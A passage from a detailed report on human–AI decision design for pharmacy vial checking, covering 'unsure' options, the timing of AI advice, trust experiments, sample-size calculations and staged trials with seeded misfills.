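In the line-up study, which Perfect and Weber (2012) describe further in *How should witnesses regulate the accuracy of their identification decisions*, some witnesses had to choose first and could withdraw their answer afterwards, while others could withhold an answer from the start. Initial answers from witnesses who were free to withhold were stronger evidence of guilt than forced ones, with only slightly fewer correct answers. This favours showing "unsure" beside "accept" and "reject" rather than asking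 for doubts afterwards. Steblay (2012), in *Reduction of False Convictions through Improved Identification Procedures*, also reports that a "not sure" option made witnesses more accurate when they viewed photographs one at a time.

Jonathan Vallano and Steve Charman, replying to Weber and Perfect in the same publication, are more cautious. They point out that when line-up reforms reduce false identifications, they usually reduce correct ones too. They also ask what the police should do after a "don't know", for example whether to show the same line-up again. But they think the answer is still informative, because witnesses are more likely to give it when the suspect is innocent. If pharmacists responded the same way to misfills, a vial marked "unsure" would be more likely than average to be misfilled.

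*Just say 'I don't know'* (Godwin and Hout, 2023) found no such link in a visual search task, using data from 173 students who looked for the letter "o" among overlapping letters. Half the displays contained one, and about half the students had an "I don't know" key. They used it on fewer than 2% of the clearest displays and much more often on the most crowded ones, where students without the key did no better than chance. They used it equally often whether or not the letter was there, so an "I don't know" response indicated that a display was hard but not whether it contained the letter. A pharmacy can learn which pattern applies to its own vials by recording the result of each follow-up check.

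AI advice may make people less willing to admit doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people faced six hard questions about visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. Without AI, and with no money at stake, they declined 17% to 44% of the time, depending on the experiment. With AI advice available, they declined 1% to 6% of the time, even though the researchers had chosen questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. They were right 9.2% of the time with AI advice, compared with 27.5% without it.

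In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. With AI advice, they still declined only 2% to 8% of the time. It made little difference whether they had to request the advice or it appeared automatically.

Film trivia is very different from product verification, and the participants had no picture to check. Marcoccia and colleagues also caution that they didn't test advice that was usually right. Still, the results suggest that a pharmacist who sees four green ticks may seldom click "unsure", however prominent the button is. Losing her doubt usually wouldn't matter, because the AI would usually be right, but when it wrongly approves a product, her doubt could stop a misfill.

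### Scoring three responses

An "unsure" option can look harmful or excellent depending on how evaluators score it. In their main accuracy analysis, Godwin and Hout scored "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Students with an "I don't know" key therefore scored lower on the harder displays than students who had to guess, although a lucky guess on an unreadable display shows no skill.

The next table gives invented results for pharmacists who check the same 100 vials, 10 of them misfills, with two buttons and with three.

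| | Two buttons: 10 misfills | Two buttons: 90 correct fills | Three buttons: 10 misfills | Three buttons: 90 correct fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted at once | 3 | 84 | 1 | 76 |
| Rejected at once | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Unsure, then released | – | – | 1 | 10 |
| Unsure, then refilled | – | – | 2 | 1 |
| **Released in the end** | **3** | **84** | **2** | **86** |

With two buttons, 91 of the 100 answers are right. With three, 82 first answers are right, 4 are wrong and 14 are "unsure". Accuracy is 82% if "unsure" counts as an error, 95% if the evaluator leaves it out and 96% if it counts as a success. Counting "unsure" as a success would also give a perfect score to someone who clicked it for all 100 vials without looking.

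The evaluator should instead track each vial to its final outcome. Pharmacists with three buttons released two misfills instead of three and sent back four good vials instead of six, but needed 14 follow-up checks. With the costs used earlier for the AI's cut-offs (1,000 for a released misfill, 5 for an unneeded refill and 2 for an extra check), the total falls from 3,030 to 2,048. That saving depends on catching one more misfill, so a real test would need many more than ten misfills.

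The evaluator also needs to know whether pharmacists chose "unsure" for the vials that were more likely to be misfills. Three of the 14 "unsure" vials were misfills, or 21%, compared with 10% of all the vials. With two buttons, pharmacists accepted 87 vials, three of which were misfills. If a manager opened 14 of those 87 at random, they would find about half a misfill on average. In this example, checking the "unsure" vials finds many more misfills than the same number of spot checks would.

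Signal detection measures can show whether the pharmacists also became better at telling the vials apart. The evaluator calculates d' and c twice, first counting only "reject" as a rejection and then counting "unsure" as one too.

| | Misfills rejected | Correct fills rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons | 7 of 10 | 6 of 90 | 2.03 | 0.49 |
| Three buttons, "reject" only | 6 of 10 | 3 of 90 | 2.09 | 0.79 |
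| Three buttons, "reject" or "unsure" | 9 of 10 | 14 of 90 | 2.29 | −0.13 |

Sensitivity changes little, and with only ten misfills the differences are not meaningful. The criterion with two buttons lies between the two criteria with three. The third button therefore lets pharmacists separate clear mismatches from doubtful ones, but it doesn't make them better at telling misfills from correct fills. The final result improves because of the follow-up.

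### Postponed work, time targets and queues

A pharmacist might use "unsure" to leave an awkward vial for the next shift. To prevent this, the pharmacist who clicks it should take the first step in resolving the doubt, immediately if the vial is within reach. Managers can also look for frequent "unsure" answers on vials with clear photographs, since the students in the search experiment rarely answered "I don't know" on easy displays. A quick click isn't evidence of avoidance. On the most crowded displays, the students answered "I don't know" faster than they reported finding the letter, presumably because they soon saw that searching was hopeless.

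Time targets could have the opposite effect. Accepting is the fastest way to finish a vial, so if managers count vials per hour, a pharmacist who opens the container falls behind. She may then avoid the "unsure" button altogether, particularly as misfills are rare and accepting is nearly always right. Godwin and Hout note that people become biased towards answering "absent" when search targets are rare, and suggest testing whether they also become less willing to answer "I don't know".

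A pharmacy that keeps targets should exclude follow-up checks from them but record the total time until each vial is released or refilled. Otherwise, staff could meet the target by clicking "unsure". Managers shouldn't rank pharmacists by how often they click "unsure", since someone who handles more unfamiliar products will have more reason for doubt.

Follow-up checks can also form a queue. An average US pharmacy fills 1,215 prescriptions a week. If its pharmacists answered "unsure" for 14% of them, as in the invented example, they would have 170 vials to recheck, which would take nearly three hours at one minute each. At 3%, they would have 36 vials and need a little over half an hour. The true rate is unknown, and the work would bunch up at busy times, when a second checker is hardest to find.

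The pharmacy can shorten the queue by requiring a second checker only for high-risk drugs or when reading the imprint doesn't resolve the doubt. It can also check the vials of waiting patients first. Each held vial needs a time limit, after which staff refill it from a different stock bottle or call a pharmacist to decide. The computer should never release a vial just because its time limit has passed.

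## Choosing when the advice appears

Concurrent advice, which researchers also call "ex-ante", is on the screen while the pharmacist is still looking at the pills. The 2023 Michigan trial used this arrangement. Second-look advice, or "ex-post", appears only after she has given a first answer. The software can show this advice for every vial, or only when it contradicts her answer, in which case a disagreement prompt asks her to confirm her answer or change it.

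### Two vials under each arrangement

Suppose two prescriptions are for paroxetine 30 mg, whose tablets carry the imprint N3. One vial was wrongly filled with 40 mg tablets, marked N4. The AI identifies them correctly, but the pharmacist misreads N4 as N3 at first glance. The other vial is correctly filled, but the AI mistakes the tablets for 40 mg. The AI advises "reject" for both.

| | Misfill, AI right | Correct fill, AI wrong |
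|---|---|---|
| Concurrent advice | A red cross beside "imprint" sends her back to the tablet before she answers | The same cross suggests a mismatch before she has read the tablet, so she may reject a good vial |
| Second look on every vial | She accepts, then sees the cross. She may look again or defend her answer | She accepts after reading N3 herself, so she has grounds to overrule the cross |
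| Disagreement prompt | As above, but the advice arrives as an interruption | As above, but the prompt stops a vial that was ready to go |

Concurrent advice can cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first information one receives. The risk is real, since pharmacists in the 2023 trial often looked at the match plot before the pills. Asking pharmacists for an answer before showing the advice avoids this, but it allows confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for a view one already holds. A pharmacist who has just clicked "accept" after seeing N3 may be inclined to see N3 again on a second look.

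If the AI approves the misfill and the pharmacist also misreads the imprint, the patient gets the wrong tablets under all three arrangements. With advice on every vial, she sees four green ticks just after making the mistake. Timing matters more when she would have read N4 correctly on her own. Concurrent ticks might stop her from reading the imprint closely. With a second look, she reads it and rejects the vial, but the advice then gives her a reason to change her correct answer.

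### What the 2026 experiment measured

Kim and colleagues tested two of these arrangements with 50 pharmacists between April and December 2024. Each pharmacist checked 100 vials with concurrent advice, 100 with disagreement prompts and 100 without AI, in varying order. The study did not test second-look advice on every vial. The wording of the disagreement prompt depended on the pharmacist's answer, for example "You selected Accept. The AI disagrees. Confirm or change your response". After each check with AI, the software showed the pharmacist whether she and the AI had been right, and she rated her trust in the AI from 0 to 100. The main outcome was the change in trust from one rating to the next.

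Timing significantly affected the change in trust in only one of the four combinations of fill and advice, when the AI wrongly rejected a correct fill. Trust fell by an average of 18.1 points if the pharmacist had accepted the vial and a prompt challenged her. It fell by 16.0 points with concurrent advice, and by 10.8 points if she had also rejected the vial, so that no prompt appeared. Kim and colleagues suggest that pharmacists especially notice a false alarm about a correct decision, and have less reason to blame the software for a mistake they made too.

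The gap between 18.1 and 16.0 is small, about 0.15 standard deviations. The comparison is exploratory, because each pharmacist's first answers determined which vials triggered a prompt. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of being contradicted from that of being interrupted, since the two always occurred together.

A larger difference appears when all the vials are combined. Trust moved up or down by an average of 15.8 points after a prompt, 6.1 with concurrent advice and 2.8 when the AI silently agreed. Most of this difference comes from how often the AI was wrong in each group, so it is not strong evidence that interruptions unsettle people. The AI was wrong in 81% of cases with a prompt, 18% with concurrent advice and 1% with silent agreement. Applying the experiment's overall averages for AI errors and successes to those shares would give movements of 13.4, 5.3 and 3.2 points,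 without any effect of timing.

### Resolving the counts in the results table

The results table gives a different number of cases from the mix of vials that Kim and colleagues describe. For the block with concurrent advice, the figures are:

| | Expected from the stated mix | Printed | With the two error counts exchanged | Expected from the 2023 trial's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fill, AI accepts | 3,000 | 2,868 | 2,868 | 3,000 |
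| Misfill, AI rejects | 950 | 1,088 | 1,088 | 1,100 |
| Correct fill, AI rejects | 800 | 76 | 800 | 800 |
| Misfill, AI accepts | 250 | 800 | 76 | 100 |

The paper appears to have swapped the counts for the two kinds of AI error, while leaving the trust figures in the right rows. The overall mean and standard deviation for prompted cases imply an average squared change in trust of 933. Combining the four rows gives 933 if the two counts are exchanged, but 370 with the counts as printed. The 18.1-point fall in trust therefore belongs to the 769 cases in which the AI wrongly challenged an acceptance, not to the 68 cases printed beside it.

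The exchange doesn't fully explain the counts, because it leaves 76 false approvals where the stated mix has 250, and 1,088 correct rejections where that mix allows only 950. The pharmacists may instead have seen the 2023 trial's mix, with 22 correctly rejected misfills and two false approvals in every 100 vials. The counts fit that mix closely, but only a correction from the researchers could confirm it. Until then, the trust results for false approvals rest on fewer than 100 ratings per block, too few to show that timing doesn't affect those ratings.

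### Why errors moved trust more than successes

Trust changed by an average of 15.8 points after an AI error and 3.0 points after a success. Kim and colleagues call this negativity bias, meaning that people lose trust faster than they gain it. The changes shrank by about 0.4 points with each further error as the pharmacists gained experience.

Much of that ratio may come from the limits of the rating scale and the AI's error rate. Ratings can't go below 0 or above 100, so rises and falls have to roughly cancel out over a long block. If the AI is right for 82 vials in 100 and wrong for 18, the average fall must be about four and a half times the average rise. Someone who gave successes and errors equal weight would show nearly the same ratio.

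The researchers also removed unusually large changes before the analysis. With the corrected counts, the remaining changes in the concurrent block add up to a fall of about 117 points per pharmacist, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The excluded changes must therefore have added up to a net rise, and leaving them out made successes look less important. The results don't support the conclusion that five good pieces of advice will repair the damage from one bad one, particularly in a pharmacy where the AI makes far fewer errors.

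### What the counts show about decisions

Kim and colleagues report on trust but not on whether pharmacists released fewer misfills, although the trial was registered to measure both. Syfrah's copy of registration NCT06245044 lists decision accuracy and reaction time among four primary outcomes and shows that the team posted results to the registry in November 2025. Another copy, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Preventing Medication Dispensing Errors in Pharmacy Practice With Interpretable Machine Intelligence*, has the same ethics number as the paper but lists 68 participants, 18 more than the paper.

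The group does not appear to have published a companion paper on accuracy. It has published a survey of 99 pharmacists' general willingness to trust automation, in which older and more experienced pharmacists scored higher (Drug Topics, *Pharmacist Trust in AI Varies by Age and Training*, 2026). In the timing experiment, however, this willingness did not predict how trust changed from vial to vial.

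The published counts do reveal what pharmacists answered before any prompt appeared. After correction, they are:

| Fill and AI advice | First answer "accept" | First answer "reject" | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fill, AI accepts | 2,742 | 99 | 96.5% |
| Correct fill, AI rejects | 769 | 29 | 96.4% |
| Misfill, AI rejects | 95 | 950 | 90.9% |
| Misfill, AI accepts | 22 | 68 | 75.6% |

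Pharmacists accepted good vials equally often whether or not the AI had misread them, so the misread photographs were apparently no harder for people. In the 2023 trial, which showed the advice from the start, pharmacists accepted only 81% to 86% of the good vials that the AI rejected. The two experiments used different pharmacists and may have used different vials, but the comparison suggests that wrong advice caused many of the rejections of good vials. This comparison is the best evidence from pharmacists that anchoring affects this task.

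Misfills show the opposite pattern. Pharmacists missed 24% of the misfills that the AI approved and 9% of the rest. The first group had only 22 misses, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it fits the concern that both people and software misidentify look-alike tablets. No prompt appeared for those 22 vials, because the pharmacist and the AI agreed.

Most of the prompts were wrong, as 837 of the 1,031 contradicted a correct answer. Of the rest, 95 came after a pharmacist had accepted a misfill and 99 after an unneeded rejection. Kim and colleagues don't report how often the pharmacists changed their minds, and a trust score can't be used to work out how many misfills they released. They could have released anywhere from 22 of the 1,135 misfills, if they followed every correct prompt and ignored every wrong one, to 185, if they did the reverse.

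### Conflicting results from other clinicians

In an experiment reported in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025), physicians diagnosed cases while thinking aloud. Those who made an initial diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice were the most accurate, and those who had no advice were the least. The physicians who diagnosed first studied the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

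Veterinary radiologists, however, read X-rays more accurately when they saw the AI's findings from the start than when they had to record their own first, in an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues that Kim and colleagues summarise. Those who recorded their own findings first rarely revised them and rated the AI as less useful. They also agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong, which suggests they were holding on to their answers instead of weighing the advice. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study, who also answered first, were similarly slow to give up wrong answers.

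The results may conflict because the tasks differ. A physician with a written case can follow an argument about the diagnosis and find a gap in her own reasoning, but a radiologist who has already seen nothing in an image may have little new to consider. Checking a vial is closer to the radiologist's task, although the imprint gives the pharmacist something definite to look up.

Whether stubbornness does harm also depends on whether the pharmacist or the AI is usually right when they disagree. The next table compares the experiment with a hypothetical pharmacy where 2% of vials are misfilled, the AI is right 98.5% of the time, and pharmacists' first answers are as accurate as in the experiment.

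| Disagreements per 1,000 vials | Experiment | Hypothetical pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist accepts a good vial, AI rejects it | 161 | 14 |
| Pharmacist accepts a misfill, AI rejects it | 20 | 2 |
| Pharmacist rejects a good vial, AI accepts it | 21 | 34 |
| Pharmacist rejects a misfill, AI accepts it | 14 | Less than 1 |
| **Total** | **216** | **About 50** |
| **AI right** | **19%** | **About 72%** |

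Pharmacists who always kept their first answer when the AI disagreed would have been right four times out of five in the experiment, but would be wrong nearly three times out of four in the pharmacy. A design that makes people resist advice can therefore do very well in a trial with extra AI errors and worse at work.

The number of unneeded rejections, 34, may be higher than it would be in practice, because nobody in the experiment had to refill the rejected vials. With fewer unneeded rejections, the AI would be right in a smaller share of disagreements, but there would also be fewer prompts overall.

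### Making people think before they see advice

Cognitive forcing means adding design steps that make a person think about a problem before relying on advice. The best-known test with AI is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, *To Trust or to Think*, in which 199 participants chose lower-carbohydrate replacements for ingredients in meals. One group had to ask for the AI's advice, another had to wait for it, and a third had to answer before seeing it. Other groups saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation straight away, or had no AI.

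Participants who faced one of these obstacles followed wrong advice less often than those who immediately saw a recommendation with an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The obstacles were also more helpful to people who enjoy demanding mental work.

The three obstacles have very different drawbacks for a pharmacist. An average US pharmacy fills 1,215 prescriptions a week, so a five-second wait on each would add more than an hour and a half. Answering before seeing the advice adds almost no time when the AI agrees, since the pharmacist has to click "accept" or "reject" anyway. Advice on request also takes little time, but a pharmacist under pressure may never ask for it, and one who has misread a misfill as correct may feel too sure to ask.

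Later evidence doesn't show that an obstacle is enough by itself. Yin and colleagues' results support having people answer before they see the advice, but Fogliato and colleagues' results show that people can answer first and then ignore good advice. In Marcoccia and colleagues' 2026 study, which used film questions, people seldom admitted that they didn't know, and having to request the advice made little difference to this. Kim and colleagues collected workload and usability scores from the pharmacists after each block, but their paper doesn't report them, so it is unclear whether pharmacists dislike answering first as much as Buçinca's participants did.

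Another approach is to leave the advice on the screen and make it easier to check. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) tested AI explanations for chest X-rays that readers could compare with the image. When the AI was wrong, readers with these explanations looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often and spent longer looking at the X-ray. They also rejected more of the wrong recommendations, though the study treats that difference as background, not as a finding. For pills, the equivalent explanation would say which imprint the pharmacist should find. This could make concurrent advice safer and give pharmacists a reason to look again after they have answered.

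### Interrupting only when the model is confident

To reduce false challenges, Kim and colleagues suggest "confidence-gated alerts", which would suppress a prompt when the model's confidence is low. They did not test this idea, and results from the 2023 trial suggest it could also suppress correct advice. In that trial, a rule that allowed prompts only with a solid green histogram would have suppressed 16 of the AI's 22 correct rejections.

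If the same proportion applied to the 95 misfills that pharmacists in the 2026 experiment accepted and the AI correctly challenged, about 69 of those challenges would disappear. The AI also approved another 22 misfills that pharmacists had accepted, so 91 of the 117 misfills accepted at first would go unchallenged, instead of 22. This estimate is rough because it relies on a small set of vials and assumes that pharmacists' mistakes are spread evenly between confident and doubtful rejections. The number of false challenges that the rule would remove is unknown.

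As with the confidence display, part of the problem is that the rule uses the probability of the product the model names. A rule based on the probability that the vial doesn't contain the prescribed product would still show the prompt when the model splits most of its probability between two other drugs.

The cut-off should also be low for vials that the pharmacist has accepted. In the hypothetical pharmacy, she would see about 16 prompts on accepted vials per 1,000 vials, and two would be for real misfills. Under the invented costs used earlier, finding each misfill would take eight extra checks at 2 units each, or 16 units, compared with 1,000 for releasing it. Removing the lower-confidence prompts would save a few seconds but could let a misfill through.

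The reason to remove some of them is that people start to ignore alarms that are usually false, as the pharmacist who overrode the Jakafi warning did. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026), two pharmacists used software to check whether prescriptions were appropriate, a clinical task rather than a visual one. About four in five of its warnings were justified, compared with one in five prompts in the pill experiment. The pharmacists accepted 66 of the 77 warnings and overrode 11, and 10 of those 11 overrides were correct. Two people are too few to show how pharmacists in general would behave, but the contrast is a reason to treat false challenges as a harm in themselves.

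Prompts that challenge a rejection are easier to do without. They can prevent an unneeded refill, but they can also lead a pharmacist to release a misfill she has caught. In the experiment, 99 of these prompts were right and 68 were wrong. Preventing all 99 refills would save 495 units, less than the loss from releasing a single misfill. False approvals would be much rarer in practice, so a pharmacy with many unneeded refills might still find these prompts worthwhile. It should first have evidence that they don't lead pharmacists to reverse correct rejections.

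The most defensible starting point is therefore to ask for the pharmacist's answer first, and to interrupt only when she accepts a vial that the software rates as possibly wrong. The prompt could say "Check imprint: N3 or N4?" so that she looks at the tablet instead of disputing the software's conclusion. If she has answered "unsure", the software should not show its approval before she has opened the container, because that could settle her doubt without a check.

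The evidence for this choice is limited to the first answers in one experiment and mixed results from other clinicians, so a pharmacy should compare it with concurrent advice before adopting it. It also depends on pharmacists continuing to check carefully before they first answer. A pharmacist who expects a prompt whenever something is wrong may start clicking "accept" after a shorter look, and then neither a prompt nor a proper check would catch the misfills that the AI approves.

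## Testing the design and monitoring it in a working pharmacy

In the Michigan trial, 24% of prescriptions were misfilled, and Lester and colleagues had lowered the AI's accuracy from 98.46% to 79%. Misfills and AI errors are both rare in a working pharmacy, so the trial's results may not apply there.

The difference is greatest for false approvals. In the trial, two of the 62 vials that the AI approved were misfills, or one in 31. If 1% of a pharmacy's vials are misfills and the AI wrongly approves 1.54% of those, which is its overall error rate, about one approval in 6,300 is wrong. A pharmacy of average size would then see one every five weeks. Look-alike tablets could make wrong approvals more frequent, but a pharmacist who shares the work with colleagues might still go months without seeing one.

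### When misfills and AI errors are rare

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that low prevalence made people more willing to answer "absent" (a shift in criterion, in signal detection terms) but did not reduce their ability to tell displays with a target from those without one (their sensitivity).

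The unaided pharmacists in the Michigan trial had a d' of 2.49 and a c of 0.36. If the rarity of misfills raised c to 1.0 without changing d', they would catch 60% of misfills instead of 81%, and reject 1.2% of good vials instead of 5.4%. If 1% of vials were misfilled, their overall accuracy would rise from 94.5% to 98.4%. A pharmacist would be unlikely to notice this change in herself, because she would send back fewer good vials and rarely hear about the misfills she missed.

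Some of these misses are hasty clicks. When Fleck and Mitroff (*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, 2007) let people take back an answer, most of the effect disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that it persisted in harder searches even when people could correct themselves. An undo button that works until the vial reaches the collection shelf is therefore worth having, but it won't be enough on its own.

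A pharmacist's check is more like face matching than like searching for an object in clutter, because she compares two pictures. In *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, Papesh and Goldinger (2014) found that people matching faces also missed more mismatched pairs when such pairs were rare.

Automation whose reliability stays constant has a similar effect. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people operate a flight simulator while software monitored the engine gauges. Participants also had to catch the faults that the software missed. They caught 82% of these when the software's reliability kept changing and 33% when it stayed constant. In a second experiment, their only task was to watch the gauges, and they caught the missed faults efficiently in both conditions.

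That second result raises a doubt about the pharmacy experiments. Lester and colleagues made sure over a video call that each participant had a quiet room, and the participants had only one task, whereas a pharmacist at a counter also answers the telephone. A quiet simulation could miss the complacency the designer is worried about. None of the Michigan experiments varied how rare the misfills were, either.

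### A week of 1,215 prescriptions

An average US pharmacy fills 1,215 prescriptions a week. If 1% of them are misfills when they reach the pharmacist, there are 12 misfills and 1,203 correct fills. An AI that flags every misfill and wrongly rejects 1.54% of the correct fills would raise 12 true flags and 19 false ones, so about two in five flags would point to a real misfill.

The AI approves the other 1,184 correct fills. Pharmacists in the trial rejected 5.9% of such fills with the histogram and 0.8% with the match plot alone. At those rates, they would wrongly reject about 70 vials a week with the histogram and about 10 without it. With the histogram, the pharmacists' own caution would therefore cause far more unnecessary work than the AI's false flags.

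The example depends on these assumptions:

- The 1% is invented, since the true share is unknown.
- The AI flags every misfill. This is generous, since look-alike tablets fool it.
- The 1.54% is simply 100 minus the model's overall accuracy. Nobody has measured its false rejections separately.
- The model knows every product that the pharmacy dispenses.
- The pharmacy is an average one, and it photographs every vial.
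- Pharmacists reject approved vials as often as they did in the trial.

The last assumption is probably the weakest. Pharmacists without AI rejected 5.4% of good vials in the trial, which would be 65 a week. A pharmacy that refilled 65 good vials every week would surely try to reduce that number. Rejecting a vial had no downside in the simulation, and misfills were common enough to justify suspicion, so both the 70 and the 10 may be too high. A pharmacy should look for the gap between them when it tests the displays.

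Varying the first assumption and keeping the rest gives this:

| Misfills among vials reaching the pharmacist | True flags a week | False flags a week | Flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 19 | 6% |
| 0.5% | 6 | 19 | 25% |
| 1% | 12 | 19 | 40% |
| 2% | 24 | 18 | 57% |

Needless rejections of approved vials hardly change from row to row, but the ratio of false to true flags does. At a misfill rate of 0.1%, a pharmacist sees about 15 false flags for each true one and has good reason to start dismissing them. A developer who doesn't know the local misfill rate can't tell which row applies to the pharmacy.

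### Running the AI silently

The easiest way to test the AI in a working pharmacy is to let it judge every vial for several weeks while the pharmacists work as usual without seeing its advice. A second pharmacist examines each vial on which the AI and the first pharmacist disagreed, along with a random sample of those on which they agreed. She has to do this before the vials leave the pharmacy, because it would be wrong to let a patient take home a flagged vial without a second check for the sake of a clean experiment.

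Silent running replaces the invented figures with local ones for the misfill rate, the false rejection rate and the share of prescriptions for products the model wasn't trained to recognise. It also provides the data to check calibration separately for "accept" and "reject". The pharmacy needs around 6,500 correct fills, or between five and six weeks' work, to measure a false rejection rate of about 1.5% to within 0.3 percentage points.

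False approvals take much longer to measure. Even if the AI approves none of 300 misfills, its true rate of false approval could be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Collecting 300 misfills takes about 25 weeks if there are 12 a week, and nearly six years if there is one a week.

Staff can test the AI on vials they have filled wrongly on purpose, well away from the dispensing area, and photographed with the pharmacy's own camera. They should favour look-alike drugs, neighbouring strengths of the same drug, vials with mixed contents, and mix-ups that would do serious harm. The next test also needs the vials that the AI wrongly approves. Before testing starts, the pharmacy should write down which results would end the project.

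### A simulation with enough false approvals

Next, pharmacists try the design on photographs, where nobody can be harmed. Earlier experiments suggest several ways of improving this test. Each pharmacist should use every display being compared, and each vial should appear equally often with each display, in an order that varies between pharmacists. The false approvals should come from a large pool, so that the result doesn't depend on one or two pairs of tablets. They should also be errors the model actually made, shown with the confidence it gave at the time, because the confidence for an invented error would have to be invented too.

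The simulation would also be more like real pharmacy work if pharmacists did not learn after each vial whether they were right, and if rejecting a vial had a drawback, such as a 20-second wait that stands in for the refill.

The test needs separate blocks of vials to measure how pharmacists respond to false approvals and how they perform when misfills are rare. The first block can include many AI errors. The second can have 500 vials with only five misfills and a few interruptions, which takes about 40 minutes at five seconds a vial. With 44 pharmacists, the second block yields 220 decisions on misfills, too few to compare two similar displays but enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%.

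### Calculating the sample size

The number that matters is how many false approvals the pharmacists judge, and the total number of vials says little about it. For two separate groups, the usual formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of decisions needed in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the catch rates that the evaluator wants to distinguish. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. In the Michigan trial, pharmacists with the match plot alone caught about 77% of falsely approved misfills. If a new display is worth adopting only when it raises this to 87%, then:

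n = 7.84 × (0.177 + 0.113) ÷ 0.01 = 228

That calculation would be right if every decision came from a different pharmacist. Decisions by the same pharmacist tend to be alike, so ten vials judged by one pharmacist give less information than ten vials judged by ten. Evaluators therefore multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of false approvals per pharmacist and ICC is the intraclass correlation, a measure of how alike one person's decisions are. The table uses an assumed ICC of 0.1, which a pilot study should check.

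| False approvals per pharmacist | Decisions needed per display | Pharmacists needed per display |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 251 | 126 |
| 10 | 433 | 44 |
| 30 | 889 | 30 |

Increasing the number of false approvals from two to ten reduces the number of pharmacists needed per display by 82. Increasing it further to thirty reduces that number by only 14 more and makes the AI look so unreliable that pharmacists may ignore it, so ten is a sensible compromise. If each pharmacist uses both displays, the study usually needs fewer people because each person's results with one display can be compared with their own results with the other.

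Some pharmacies will buy the AI to save time and will require only that it does no harm. Testing this takes a larger study, because a small trial could find "no significant difference" in missed misfills even if the AI made pharmacists miss more of them. If pharmacists catch 90% of misfills with or without the AI, and the pharmacy would tolerate a drop of at most three percentage points, the evaluator needs about 1,570 misfills checked with the AI and as many without it, before any allowance for clustering.

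### Seeded misfills in a staged trial

A simulation can't reproduce a twelve-hour shift or six months of green ticks. To measure overreliance under those conditions, the evaluator has to plant misfills in the ordinary queue and make certain that none reaches a patient. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that security officers see. In a pharmacy, the procedure could run as follows:

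1. A coordinator who does no checking fills a vial with the wrong product and labels it for a fictitious patient. No real person then waits for it, and the order stays out of billing.
2. The coordinator enters the vial's serial number on a list that the checking pharmacists can't see, and the till refuses to sell it.
3. The vial joins the queue with whatever advice the AI really gives.
4. A scan at the collection shelf stops the vial if the pharmacist has approved it, and the coordinator takes it away.
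5. At closing time, the coordinator counts the seeded vials. If one is missing, nothing leaves the shelf until someone finds it.

The pharmacists should agree beforehand to the use of seeded vials, knowing that the vials will come but not when. Managers should not see individual results, because fear of discipline would change how the pharmacists check during the trial.

In the first stage, one pharmacy uses the AI while a second pharmacist rechecks every vial. If that goes well, the second stage could randomly assign ten pharmacies to use the AI and ten to work without it. Planting five misfills a week for 24 weeks would give each pharmacy 120. Half should be misfills that the AI approves and half misfills that it rejects, because a pharmacist who saw only false approvals would soon learn to distrust every approval.

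This gives 600 falsely approved misfills in each group. If we also assume an ICC of 0.02 within pharmacies, these are equivalent to about 275 independent decisions, slightly more than the 228 needed to detect the ten-point difference.

The seeded misfills slightly distort the results because they raise the number of misfills in an average week from 12 to 17, and knowing about them may keep people alert. If so, vigilance could fall when the trial ends, which is a reason to keep a few seeds permanently. In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a good criterion during long stretches when targets were rare. Ten minutes of practice each week on photographs that include many misfills might also help and would be easy to arrange, but nobody appears to have tried it with pharmacists.

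### What to log

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Photograph, prescribed product and the model's full set of probabilities | Rechecking old decisions with a new model or cut-off |
| Advice and confidence as the pharmacist saw them, with software version | Separating the model's faults from the display's |
| First answer, final answer and any reason for "unsure" | Measuring over- and underreliance |
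| Times of the first answer, the advice and the final answer | Detecting hurried checks |
| Whether someone opened the container | Checking that "unsure" leads to a real examination |
| Hours into the shift and length of the queue | Finding the conditions in which checks get worse |
| Result of any recheck, refill or patient complaint | Establishing what was really in the vial |

The last row is the hardest to fill in and the most valuable. Nobody checks most approved vials again before they leave, so the pharmacy needs to audit a random sample. The 5% rate that Wisconsin sets for technicians' checks would be a reasonable start, and would mean auditing 61 vials a week, or about 3,200 a year. If a year's audit finds no misfills, the true rate among approved vials could still be almost one in a thousand, or roughly one a week. The audit would catch a large failure quickly, but it couldn't rule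 out a low rate of misfills.

### Signs of rubber-stamping

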